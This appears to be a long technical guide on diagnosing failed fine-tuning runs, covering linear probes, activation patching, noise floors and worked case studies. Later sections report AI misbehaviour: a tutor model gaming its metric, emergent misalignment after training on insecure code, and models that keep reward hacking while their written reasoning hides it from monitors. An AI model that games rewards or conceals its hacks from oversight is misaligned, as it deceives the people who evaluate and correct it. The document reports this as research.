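If tuning rotates a representation, a probe trained before tuning can fail even though the information is still there. Suppose the activations for two classes form equal round clouds whose centers are a distance D apart, and the old probe measures position along the line between them. If tuning turns that line through an angle θ, the old probe measures a separation of only D cos θ, which is 87% of D at 30 degrees, half at 60 and zero at 90. Beyond 90 degrees, it ranks the classes in reverse. A new probe would still measure the full distance D.

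### Base-model probes on distilled models

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, ran three of the four tests on four base models and the reasoning models that DeepSeek distilled from them. The probes detected harmful requests in XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. For example, "kill" appears both in a request about killing a Python process and in one about killing a person.

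| Base model | Base probe on base model (AUC) | Base probe on distilled model | Distilled model's own probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |

Distillation rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by more than 30 degrees, yet the old probes worked about as well as before. By the cosine rule, they should have kept 82 to 86% of the separation available in the distilled models, but they kept 88 to 98%. A probe's score depends only on movement along its weight vector, so some of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the score. Results were similar for the ordinary chat versions of the same base models.

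The probes' cutoffs carried over less well than their rankings. On a second set of prompts, the base models' probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. They flagged 38 to 68% when applied to the distilled models with the same cutoff. Reusing an old probe therefore requires recalibrating it.

These results show similar accuracy but don't rule out a loss. For one of the distilled models, the data are compatible with a drop in AUC of up to 0.045, and the true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the repeated tests shared most of their training prompts. Tsatsos left out models trained only with reinforcement learning because the available ones had barely changed. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, so testing a probe on them wouldn't show whether it still works after a real change.

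### What a high probe score can mean

A probe can score well for reasons mostly unrelated to the property it is meant to detect. A control task checks for this by keeping the activations but replacing the labels with arbitrary ones. If the probe learns the arbitrary labels almost as well as the real ones, its score on the real labels mostly reflects its flexibility.

Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How". Distillation rotated these by similar angles, so the rotation of more than 30 degrees was not specific to safety.

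Another control used no language model, just a classifier given only the characters of each prompt. It reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes. On the second set of prompts, it reached 0.640 and the probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached only 0.669, so that probe may have detected little more than alarming words.

Probes can also learn shortcuts. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) studied how models that take both images and text handle simple diagrams of labeled nodes joined by arrows. One of their early probes was meant to predict the color of node A. It scored 100% on some parts of the image by outputting whatever color was there, whether or not the node was A. The researchers fixed this by adding training diagrams that had no node A and labeling them as having no answer.

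Even a sound probe shows only that information is available in the activations. The probe learns its own way to decode the activations, and the model's later layers may decode them differently or not use them. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

At positions where the probe beat chance, Yoshida and colleagues replaced the activations with an uninformative average, then compared the effect with replacing the same number of random positions. For questions about a node's shape, replacing the probe's positions late in the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL 8B lowered accuracy by 56 points more than replacing random ones. The difference was 10 points halfway through the language part and zero near the end, although probes could still decode information about the image there. By then, the positions that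 produce the answer presumably already held the necessary information.

### Better answers from the same information

In the same diagram study, training improved a model's answers without making the information easier to decode. Qwen3-VL 8B originally identified an arrow's direction 53.9% of the time, barely better than guessing, although probes could decode the direction from its activations. Yoshida and colleagues then fine-tuned only the language part on 4,900 diagram questions. Accuracy rose to 70.8% on arrow direction and from 40.6% to 66.0% on the number of arrows leaving a node.

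The image-processing part did not change, so it supplied the same information as before. Probe accuracy also stayed largely the same across the layers of the language part. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that training mainly taught the model to use signals it already had.

They caution that a linear probe can miss changes in nonlinear processing or in the last steps before the answer. They add that their training method, a small LoRA add-on, may have been too limited to reorganize the activations in a way that probes would detect.

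The model may also have lacked some of the information. On questions about whether a two-arrow path connected two nodes, training the language part raised accuracy only from 55.9% to 59.1%, while training the image-processing part as well raised it to 68.0%. The same model can therefore fail to use information it has for one question and lack some of the information it needs for another.

### When post-training makes the answers worse

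*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with the models' answers in six base models and their post-trained versions: two sizes of Gemma 3, plus Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5. The main task was to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI. The texts were short chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries.

Most models gave nearly the same answer to every text, so Laubrock measured how strongly each model leaned toward "AI" by comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers. The score for this leaning, d′, comes from the AUC:

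d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A d′ of 0 is chance, 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, and 2 corresponds to 0.92. A negative d′ means that the model leaned more toward "AI" for human texts than for AI texts. A general bias toward one answer can't cause this, because it shifts every text by the same amount.

The probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for chats, 2.66 for news and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers were mostly near chance, and often below it. Post-training made them worse in 14 of 18 comparisons and lowered d′ by an average of 0.34 across the six families. Simple word counts separated the texts about as well as the probes did, so the clues the models failed to use were fairly ordinary.

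Laubrock then tested probes trained on the base model on the post-trained model, and vice versa. Each prompt contained the text, followed by the question and a cue for the answer. Probes trained on activations at the text positions dropped by at most 0.15 in d′ on average when tested on the other model. At the last position, where the model produces its answer, the drop was 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network.

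Each model's own probe still worked at that last position, though in four of the six families post-training made it weaker on at least one kind of text. The representation of the text had therefore survived largely intact, while post-training had rotated, and sometimes weakened, the information at the point where the model answers. (Many of the probes for news and textbook summaries had perfect scores at the text positions, which could hide a small loss. The chat probes did not, and they also lost little.)

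### Swapping activations between checkpoints

Probes can't show that these changes caused the different answers, so Laubrock used activation patching, which is similar to token swapping but replaces activations instead of words. Laubrock ran one model, the donor, on a prompt and saved its activations at one layer. Laubrock then ran the other model, the recipient, on the same prompt, replacing its activations at chosen positions in that layer with the donor's. The recipient's later layers completed the computation. This works between checkpoints of the same model because their activations are still similar enough for each to continue from the other's.

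For Apertus, SFT lowered d′ on textbook summaries from 0.43 to −0.04. Exchanging activations at layer 16 of 32 had these effects:

| Activations exchanged | Base model with SFT activations | SFT model with base activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| At the text | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| After the text | −0.42 | 0.41 |

Swapping the two models' activations at the text made almost no difference. Swapping them at the question and answer cue transferred the whole change in behavior. This suggests that SFT changed the readout, because the model collects information from the text and turns it into an answer at those later positions. The drop to −0.42 is larger than the original effect of SFT, so mixing two models also has its own effects.

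Post-training repaired a readout on another task. In every model, probes could tell perfectly or almost perfectly whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. But the base models' own answers had a d′ of only −0.88 for Apertus and 0.80 for OLMo 2. SFT raised Apertus to 4.54, the highest possible value, and OLMo 2 to 3.36. Inserting the SFT models' activations after the statement, again at layer 16, fully repaired both base models' answers.

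SFT also changed how OLMo 2 represented a negated statement, not just the readout. Patching the fine-tuned model's layer-12 activations at the statement itself into the base model reproduced 82% of the repair, and the base model's later layers could use them correctly. In Apertus, the same patch reproduced at most 23%. By the middle of the network, the difference had reached the positions after the statement in all four models that Laubrock traced. Patching shows where a difference is at a given layer, but the model may have computed it earlier and somewhere else.

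The change in readout also involved layers well before the last. When Laubrock combined the first 8 layers of the tuned Apertus with the remaining 24 layers of its base model, the better of the two, the hybrid's d′ on textbook summaries was −0.50. The results therefore only partly support the superficial alignment hypothesis. Most of what probes could read from the text survived tuning, but the change began early in the network and had a large effect on the answers.

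### Teaching the model to use the wrong clue

The training data can determine whether the readout improves or gets worse. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 news articles correctly labeled "human" or "AI". Compared with training on the conversations alone, adding the articles raised d′ from −0.06 to 2.18 on newspaper segments and from −0.12 to 1.39 on textbook summaries, but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.58 on chat messages.

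The model got worse at judging chats because the clues that mark AI writing in news can mark human writing in chats. A probe trained on the base model's activations for news also ranked the chats the wrong way round. Its scores for individual chats correlated at 0.68 with the tuned model's answers, compared with 0.04 with the answers of a model trained on random labels. A probe trained on the chats themselves worked nearly as well after fine-tuning as before, so the information was still there, but fine-tuning had taught the model to use a different feature.

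The size of a change in activations is a poor guide to its effect on a model's answers. Training on random labels changed the activations at the answer position enough that moving a probe between models lowered its d′ by 0.86 on newspaper segments, yet the answers for those texts stayed at chance. The experiment doesn't explain why the official fine-tuning of OLMo 2 made its authorship judgments worse, because training on the conversations alone didn't reproduce the decline. The models were also fairly small, with 4 to 12 billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently.

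### Thin wrappers and new directions

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning can leave a model's old abilities in place and change how the model uses them. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, they studied small networks whose abilities they could control. In one task, they took a network that could count how often one letter appeared in a string and fine-tuned it to count another letter.

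In some of the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same number, q. A network could keep counting the first letter and add q, which gives the right answer on those examples but fails on strings where the difference isn't q. Jain and colleagues called such a small added step a wrapper. A model with a wrapper computes g(f(x)), where f is the original ability and g is the wrapper.

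Pruning a few weights or neurons was often enough to remove the wrapper and restore the old behavior. A linear probe could still recover the original outputs, and a few steps of further training on some of the original data revived the ability. Experiments with language models trained on simple children's stories supported these results.

Fast relearning is therefore a sign that training hid an ability without removing it. It is also a safety concern, because fine-tuning on an unrelated task can accidentally undo the wrapper that suppressed a harmful ability. But the networks studied were mostly small and artificial, and the wrapper result applies when the starting model already has an ability relevant to the new task. It doesn't show that fine-tuning can never build a new ability.

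Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Llama, Mistral and other models in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, and found that some representations carry over better than others. They subtracted the average activations for false statements from those for true ones to find a "truthfulness direction" in each model. The directions in the base and tuned models were very similar, and they could steer the tuned model with the base model's direction.

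By contrast, the tuned model's direction for refusing harmful requests worked in the base model, but the base model's had only a limited effect in the tuned model. The pattern was reversed for factual knowledge. Activations from the base model nearly always worked when inserted into the tuned model, but activations from the tuned model often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues concluded that the tuned model could still use the base model's representations of facts but had also developed new ones.

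This is compatible with Tsatsos's finding that old probes still detected harmful requests after tuning. A probe only has to separate the requests, while a steering direction has to make the model refuse or comply. Training could leave the requests separable by the old probe but change the steering direction's effect on the model's behavior. A model's refusal score can also stay the same while its internal representations change.

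### How much change is just noise?

Two runs of the same training recipe don't produce identical activations. Before crediting a difference to the training method, researchers need to know the noise floor, which is how much two such runs differ by chance.

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured this change in Qwen3-1.7B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which describes a layer's activations with a few active features from a large dictionary. For each model, they listed the 10,000 pairs of features, one from each of two layers, that were most strongly active together over 500 pieces of general text. They defined the distance between two models as the share of pairs on either list that appeared on only one.

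| Training | Distance between repeated runs | Distance from the starting model | Runs beyond the noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

Only SFT clearly changed the model's internal representations. Even with SFT, the distance between two repeated runs was more than half the distance from either run to the starting model, so chance could account for much of the change seen in a single comparison. DPO's results were borderline, and GRPO's were within the noise.

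GRPO did make the model more accurate at its training task, which was calling software functions. Chen and colleagues measured activations on general text, so they could have missed a change that appears only when the model calls functions.

Noise can also obscure a change that all the runs share. Suppose each run moves the activations by a shared change of size s and a random change of size n, and that the shared change and all the random changes are at right angles to one another. In straight-line distance, each run is then √(s² + n²) from the starting model, and any two runs are √2·n apart. If s equals n, the two distances are the same, so comparing them would miss the shared change even though it is as large as the noise. Averaging the changes from many runs could reveal it, because the random parts would partly cancel.

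To claim that training had no important effect, researchers must decide in advance how large a change would matter and then show that the real change was smaller. Chen and colleagues did not run such a test, so they describe the GRPO result only as a failure to detect a change.

A few repeated runs also can't give strong statistical evidence, however large the effect. If the starting model were no different from one more run, each of the k + 1 models would be equally likely to differ most from the rest. The smallest possible p-value from k runs is therefore 1/(k + 1), which is 0.2 for four runs. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 takes at least 19 runs. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 SFT models, all of which were beyond the noise floor.

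Hardware can add to the noise. Rebuilding the same list of features on a different type of GPU changed it by about as much as training with a new random seed. Chen and colleagues first reported that DPO's effect grew with more training, but withdrew the claim after rebuilding all the lists on one type of GPU.

Their comparison with the starting model also ruled out an apparent effect of reinforcement learning. In the model trained with GRPO, a small share of features accounted for a large share of the total activity, but the starting model had the same pattern.

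A change above the noise floor may not explain the new behavior. When Chen and colleagues disrupted the features that SFT had affected most, the tuned model's output changed far more than when they disrupted random features. But further tests gave no consistent evidence that SFT had made those features more important. They therefore claim a change in structure, but not a change in how the model computes its answers.

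### Which fault do the probes point to?

| Probes and answers | Likely fault | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model's own probe beats its controls | The information is absent | Data that teaches the missing information |
| The tuned model's own probe works, but its answers don't follow it | The information is present but unused | Examples that connect the information to the right answer |
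| The answers follow a probe for some other property | Training strengthened the wrong feature | Examples in which the two properties disagree |

Absent information is the hardest of these faults to establish, because a linear probe can miss information that is spread over several positions or stored nonlinearly. Trying other layers and a more flexible probe reduces this risk, but a more flexible probe needs stricter controls. If a probe trained on the starting model finds the information and one trained on the tuned model doesn't, training may have destroyed it, and an earlier checkpoint is a better place to restart.

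When the information is present but unused, a fairly small amount of training may be enough, as with the arrows in the diagrams. Patching, which here means replacing the model's activations with those from a model that answers correctly, can help confirm this. If patching only the positions after the text fixes the answer, the problem is probably in the readout.

Ordinary test questions may not reveal that training has strengthened the wrong feature if the right and wrong features usually agree. In Jain and colleagues' counting task, for example, strings where the two counts differ by some number other than q would expose the shortcut, and adding such strings to the training data would stop it from working.

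## In what order should a failed run be tested?

A good order starts with results the developer already has and leaves retraining until last. Checking that the evaluation loaded the right model, for example, comes before probing, which takes labeled examples, control tasks and access to the weights. Later tests are also easier to interpret once earlier ones have ruled out simpler explanations.

### From cheap to costly

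The disappointing score should be tested first, because it may be wrong. Running the starting model through the same evaluation should reproduce its known score. Comparing the saved weights with the starting ones will show whether the update was stored, and reading twenty answers will often reveal a wrong chat format or a length limit that cuts answers short.

The score may also be noisy. Suppose both models answer the same n questions, of which only the tuned model answers b correctly and only the starting model answers c correctly. The gain is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is about

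√(b + c)/n

This accounts for random variation from the choice of test questions, but not from the training run. Estimating the variation between training runs takes at least one more run with a different random seed.

The training logs come next, since reading them takes little effort. If the loss or reward hardly improved even on the training examples, the problem lies in the optimizer, the data pipeline or a lack of reward signal, and it's too early to judge the objective. If it did improve, the results on new examples and the goal score can help distinguish poor generalization from a bad objective. For GRPO, the logs should include the share of groups that contain both successes and failures, because the model learns nothing from the other groups.

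The next step is to try to get the behavior from the starting model, both by putting a few examples in the prompt and by sampling many answers. This takes some computing time but no training, and it gives an idea of how much the model must change to reach the goal.

Per-token divergence and Δlog p require running both models over a few hundred answers of known quality. This is worth doing before scaling the update, because if the good answers have become less likely relative to the bad ones, a larger update will probably make things worse. The bad answers need to have the faults that the model's own answers are likely to have, because a test that contrasts excellent answers with absurd ones is too easy to pass.

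Scaling the update takes a full evaluation at each value of α, but it separates the effect of the update's size from the effect of its direction, which no measurement of the tuned model alone can do. The developer should score any saved checkpoints at the same time, because they lie on the path that training took, which may curve away from the straight line between the starting and tuned models.

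Probing is most useful when the starting model succeeds with a prompt but scaling the update up or down doesn't work. The result then helps the developer decide what data to collect. Retraining with new data or a new reward takes the most resources. If the developer changes the data, the reward and the learning rate all at once, they won't know why the first run failed, even if the new one succeeds.

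Developers who fine-tune a closed model through a company's servers usually can't follow the whole sequence, because they can't see the weights and may not get intermediate checkpoints. They can only evaluate, prompt and retrain the model, and measure Δlog p if the company provides log-probabilities for given text.

| Results | Likely fault | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Loss or reward flat on the training examples | Failed optimization, a set-up error or no reward signal | Check the data and learning rate, then retrain |
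| Objective improves on training examples only | Poor generalization | Add more varied data |
| Objective improves on new examples, but the goal score falls | An objective that misses the goal | Change the reward or the examples |
| Prompting works, good answers gain, and the goal score climbs well past α = 1 | Too little change | Enlarge the update or train longer |
| Goal score peaks at an early checkpoint or a small α, well above the start | Overshoot | Use that checkpoint or that α |
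| Good answers and near misses gain equally, and the goal score barely rises at any α | Wrong direction | Add examples that separate the two |
| Gain smaller than the difference between seeds | Open: a small gain or none | Use more questions and more seeds |
| Tiny KL, and a flat goal score at every α tried | Open: an update too small to matter, or one unrelated to the goal | Try a much larger α |
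| Prompting, repeated sampling and probes all fail | Open: a missing ability, or tests too weak to find it | Try worked solutions and a more flexible probe |
| The goal score rises, but people prefer the old answers | Open: a bad score, or people who mostly judge style | Read the answers and check the facts |

### An invented case

Suppose a developer wants a customer-service model to notice when a request leaves out a necessary detail, such as an order number, and ask for it. The developer runs DPO on 2,000 pairs of answers, in which the preferred answer asks for the missing detail and the rejected one guesses. The goal score is the share of 500 new requests, each missing one detail, for which the model asks the right question. It rises only from 30% to 33%.

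**Noise and set-up.** The starting model scores 30% again in the same evaluation, so the set-up seems sound. The tuned model gets 40 requests right that the starting model got wrong, and 25 wrong that the starting model got right. The gain is 3 points, with a standard error of about 1.6 points (√65/500), so it could be chance.

The DPO loss, which is the training objective, fell from 0.69 to 0.54 on the training pairs and to 0.55 on new pairs, so the model has learned something that applies beyond the training pairs.

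**Prompting.** With three examples in its prompt, the starting model scores 71%. It can already do the task.

The KL divergence between the tuned and starting models averages only 0.4 nats per answer. On 200 new pairs, tuning raises the log probability of the good answers by an average of 1.1 and lowers that of the bad ones by an average of 2.2.

The obvious diagnosis now seems to be too little change, because the model has the ability and its predictions moved in the right direction, but not far. Most developers would train it for longer.

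**Scaling.** The developer instead scales the update, and also tests the models on 200 complete requests, for which no question is necessary:

| α | Asks the right question when a detail is missing | Asks a question when nothing is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 9% |
| 1 | 33% | 15% |
| 2 | 34% | 38% |
| 3 | 29% | 64% |

A larger update hardly helps, because it makes the model ask more questions of every kind, such as "Could you tell me more?", whether or not anything is missing. The earlier sign test couldn't detect this because every good answer was a question and every bad answer was a guess. The developer repeats the test, using questions about the wrong detail as the bad answers. Δlog p is +1.1 for the right question and +1.3 for the wrong one, so training has favored questions in general.

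**Probing.** For 88% of requests, a probe on the starting model correctly identifies which of four details is missing. A probe on the tuned model does so for 87%. Each probe works almost as well on the other model, while probes trained on shuffled labels score 26%, close to chance. Information about the missing detail is present in the model, but the model doesn't use it to choose its question.

**Retraining.** The developer replaces half of the rejected answers with ones that ask for the wrong detail, and adds 500 complete requests for which the preferred answer asks nothing. With the same number of steps and learning rate, two runs score 64% and 62%, and ask needless questions on 7% and 8% of complete requests. The KL is 0.6 nats, only slightly higher than before. For comparison, the developer trains another model on the old data for three times as long. It scores 35% and asks needless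 questions on 52% of complete requests.

The invented numbers are tidier than real ones would be. A real scaling curve might have risen to 45% before falling, in which case the update's direction would have been poor, but the developer would also have had a reason to enlarge the update a little.

### Failed optimization in BERT

An early example of diagnosing failed runs involved BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers commonly fine-tuned it to classify sentences, but runs that differed only in random seed gave very different results. They usually blamed small datasets or the model forgetting what it had learned in pretraining. *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) tested both explanations and found that neither was the cause.

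In RTE, one of their tasks, the model judges whether one piece of text follows from another. The task has 2,491 training examples and 278 development examples, and always giving the more common answer scores 53%. With the standard recipe, 25 runs averaged 50.9%, but the best reached 67.5%. Someone who trained only once could have concluded either that the recipe worked or that it failed.

The first real clue was the training loss, which stayed near log 2, or about 0.69, in the failed runs. A model has this loss when it gives each of two possible answers a probability of 0.5, so these models hadn't learned even their training examples. Mosbach and colleagues then measured the gradient in each layer and found that it had almost vanished in the lower layers. As a result, most of the network barely changed, while the top layers changed a lot.

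This also explained why forgetting had looked like the cause. The failed models had become worse at predicting Wikipedia text, and putting the original weights back into about the top 10 of the 24 layers often restored that ability. But the successful models had forgotten a little too, and the failed ones had forgotten without learning anything new. The researchers concluded that the failed optimization had damaged the top layers and caused the forgetting.

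One experiment tested the effect of dataset size by training models on 1,000 examples from each of three other tasks. Three passes over these smaller datasets produced many more failed runs than three passes over the full ones. Training for as many steps as on the full data almost eliminated the failures, leaving none on two tasks and one on the third. So the small datasets had caused failures mostly because three passes over them gave too few training steps.

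Part of the problem was a missing correction in Adam, which made early training steps too large. From the formula in the paper, I calculate that they were three to seven times their correct size over the first hundred steps. Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction and trained for 20 passes instead of three. Average accuracy on RTE rose to 67.3%, and the standard deviation between seeds fell from 4.5 points to 2.7.

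They attributed the remaining variation among runs with almost the same training loss to differences in generalization. But 2.7 points on 278 development examples is only seven or eight questions, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

The training loss and the gradients in each layer showed the optimization failure. Development accuracy alone would not have shown it, because accuracy can be equally low for a model that never learned and for one that learned its training examples but generalized badly. A single norm for the whole update could also have been misleading, since the large changes in the top layers would have hidden how little the other layers had moved. Scaling the update was unlikely to help, because a map of the loss around the models showed the failed and successful ones in separate valleys with a barrier between them.

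### A better metric and a worse tutor

The training objective never improved in the BERT runs. *The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) describes a case in which the objective improved a great deal but the model got worse.

They wanted an AI tutor to adapt its teaching to each student. The tutor received a short description of a student and planned five activities, making five choices for each, such as how much support to give. Their metric scored each choice from −1 to +1 against the student's situation and averaged all 25 scores. They first applied it to plans that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written for 2,000 invented students. Then they fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-32B, on 589 of the cases where Gemini was weak. The example answers were plans that maximized the metric.

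On the 30 cases where Gemini had scored worst, the fine-tuned model raised the metric from +0.05 to +0.42. But when 31 trained educators rated the plans without knowing which had changed, the average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. Eight unchanged plans that they also rated twice went from 4.39 to 4.51, so the educators hadn't become stricter.

The metric's formula scores each activity separately, and the student's situation stays fixed throughout, so the best possible plan is the best activity repeated five times. That is why the fine-tuned model produced such a plan every time, including for 200 new students. The most common option at each decision point made up about 49% of a plan's choices before tuning and 100% afterward.

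The change of model probably didn't cause the failure, even though Gemini wrote the original plans and Qwen wrote the new ones. On the 30 cases, the untuned Qwen model scored 0.059, almost the same as Gemini's 0.051, and repeated itself about as often. This is a good control, though no educator rated the untuned model's plans.

The educators' ratings may also have fallen because the wording of the plans was generic. The example answers described each choice with one of 100 stock phrases, and the fine-tuned model copied these almost word for word. Only 3% of the words in its descriptions of the choices also appeared in the description of the student, down from 21%. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the generic wording from that of the repetition.

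Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz then examined the weights. Between 75% and 93% of the update's squared length was in the output projection, the model's last layer. They compared this update with those from a second kind of training, which corrected one type of choice at a time and preserved the variety in the plans. Only 4.5% of the first update's squared length lay in the subspace that the second group of updates covered. In the output projection, the two kinds of update shared about half of their output directions but only 3.3% of their input directions. The overlap in output directions makes sense because both kinds of update favored some of the same choices.

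I think the researchers go too far in taking this as evidence that the gain in the metric and the collapse into repetition are separable. They trained each version once, so we don't know how much the updates from two runs of the same recipe would overlap, and Wu and colleagues found nearly perpendicular updates in models that had learned the same skill. The researchers also haven't yet removed the unshared part of the update to see whether the repetition goes away. The metric itself is suspect, because the second kind of training avoided the collapse but recovered at most about a third of the gain, so most of the gain came from repetition.

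The blind ratings showed that something was wrong, and the repetition rate showed what it was. The metric would have missed the fault, even on new students, because its gains carried over to them. Scoring each type of choice separately would have given an early warning. On new students, the score for choosing the kind of cognitive task fell from 0.24 to 0.04, and the model now gave all 200 students the same kind of task, but gains on the other four types of choice raised the average.

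An even earlier warning came before any training. The metric and the educators' ratings were nearly uncorrelated (−0.15), and the plans with the lowest and highest metric scores received nearly the same ratings. This was weak evidence because 90% of the ratings were a 4 or a 5, which left little room for differences. Adding some deliberately bad plans would have made the test better and taken far fewer resources than fine-tuning.

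### Misalignment that appears late

Some runs continue after the model has learned the intended task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give hostile and deceptive answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) asked whether the misalignment was part of learning the task or came afterward.

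One study fine-tuned 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion weights, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. As a control, it trained the same models on secure code, because any narrow fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier alignment a little. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The study counted a model as misaligned if it scored significantly worse than the version trained on secure code. Only two of the 12 met this standard with both random seeds.

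The most useful measurement came from the checkpoints. For each of the seven runs that ended up misaligned, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the latest checkpoint that was not significantly worse than the control, and measured how much of the coding task the model had learned by then:

| Model and seed | Task learned | Last safe step (of about 40) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (seed 200) | 100% | 8 |
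| Qwen3-30B-Base (seed 200) | 100% | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (seed 200) | 98.5% | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B (seed 100) | 96.6% | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (seed 100) | 93.3% | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (seed 200) | 87.2% | 28 |
| Qwen3-235B (seed 200) | 75.1% | 12 |

Five of the seven runs had overshot, since stopping them early would have kept at least 90% of the task skill and avoided detectable misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 had nearly finished learning the task after 8 steps, and most of the remaining training only added misalignment.

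A final coding score would not have shown this, because the model still wrote insecure code as intended. Testing only the final model for misalignment would have revealed the harm but wrongly suggested that the data couldn't teach the task without causing it. Without the secure-code control, the researchers couldn't have separated the effect of insecure code from the ordinary effects of fine-tuning.

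"Safe" here means the test found no significant difference, which doesn't show that there was none. Schreiber and Goldstein also tried prompts designed to bring out misalignment. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 then behaved much like its secure-code control, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained model. For Qwen, at least, stopping early may have left a misaligned tendency that ordinary prompts don't reveal.

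The diagnosis also depends on the training data. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6% of the task, and no checkpoint avoided misalignment while keeping 90% of the skill. This isn't surprising, because advice that endangers patients is already close to what the misalignment test measures. Even with insecure code, two runs became less truthful almost from the start, one after learning 5.9% of the task and the other before learning any of it. Stopping early can't fix such runs, so the data or the learning rate has to change.

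Without checkpoints, a run can still be repeated at a lower learning rate. Schreiber and Goldstein did this with GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, using 0.03 times the default rate. The gap in alignment between the insecure-code and secure-code versions shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. This is consistent with an overshoot, but a lower learning rate can also change the direction of the update, so the result doesn't show whether size or direction mattered.

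### A penalty on written reasoning

The hardest faults to find are those that also distort the measurement. Dragan and Popa (2026) reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward without properly doing the task. Developers often read a model's reasoning to find reward hacks, so the penalty discouraged the model from writing the words they look for.

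Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures from it in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The figures come from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the beginning to 36.4% by the end.

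These percentages are shares of the hacks, not of all answers, so they don't show how the number of hacks changed. For a rough estimate, suppose there were 100 hacks at the beginning and the number grew to 126, the same 26% increase as in the suspicious features. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. That is a much smaller drop than 61%, perhaps because the model still mentioned many hacks but used fewer suspicious words.

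Checking the solutions as well as the reasoning showed that the penalty had not reduced hacking and had made it harder to see. Counting hacking terms in the reasoning alone would have suggested that the penalty worked. In the test sequence, this is a case where the penalized objective improved and the goal score got worse, which calls for a different objective rather than a stronger penalty.

Google also had a comparison run in which the training signal was no longer based on the model's reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the 26% rise in suspicious features, because models often learn to exploit a reward during ordinary reinforcement learning even without such a penalty.

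Silent hacking doesn't prove that someone penalized the reasoning, because a KL penalty can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments in which open models trained with a KL penalty still learned to hack, but their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. A likely explanation is that the penalty kept the wording of the reasoning close to the starting model's while the reward changed the solutions. If so, a low KL on the reasoning would have looked reassuring, and only checking the solutions would have revealed the hacks.
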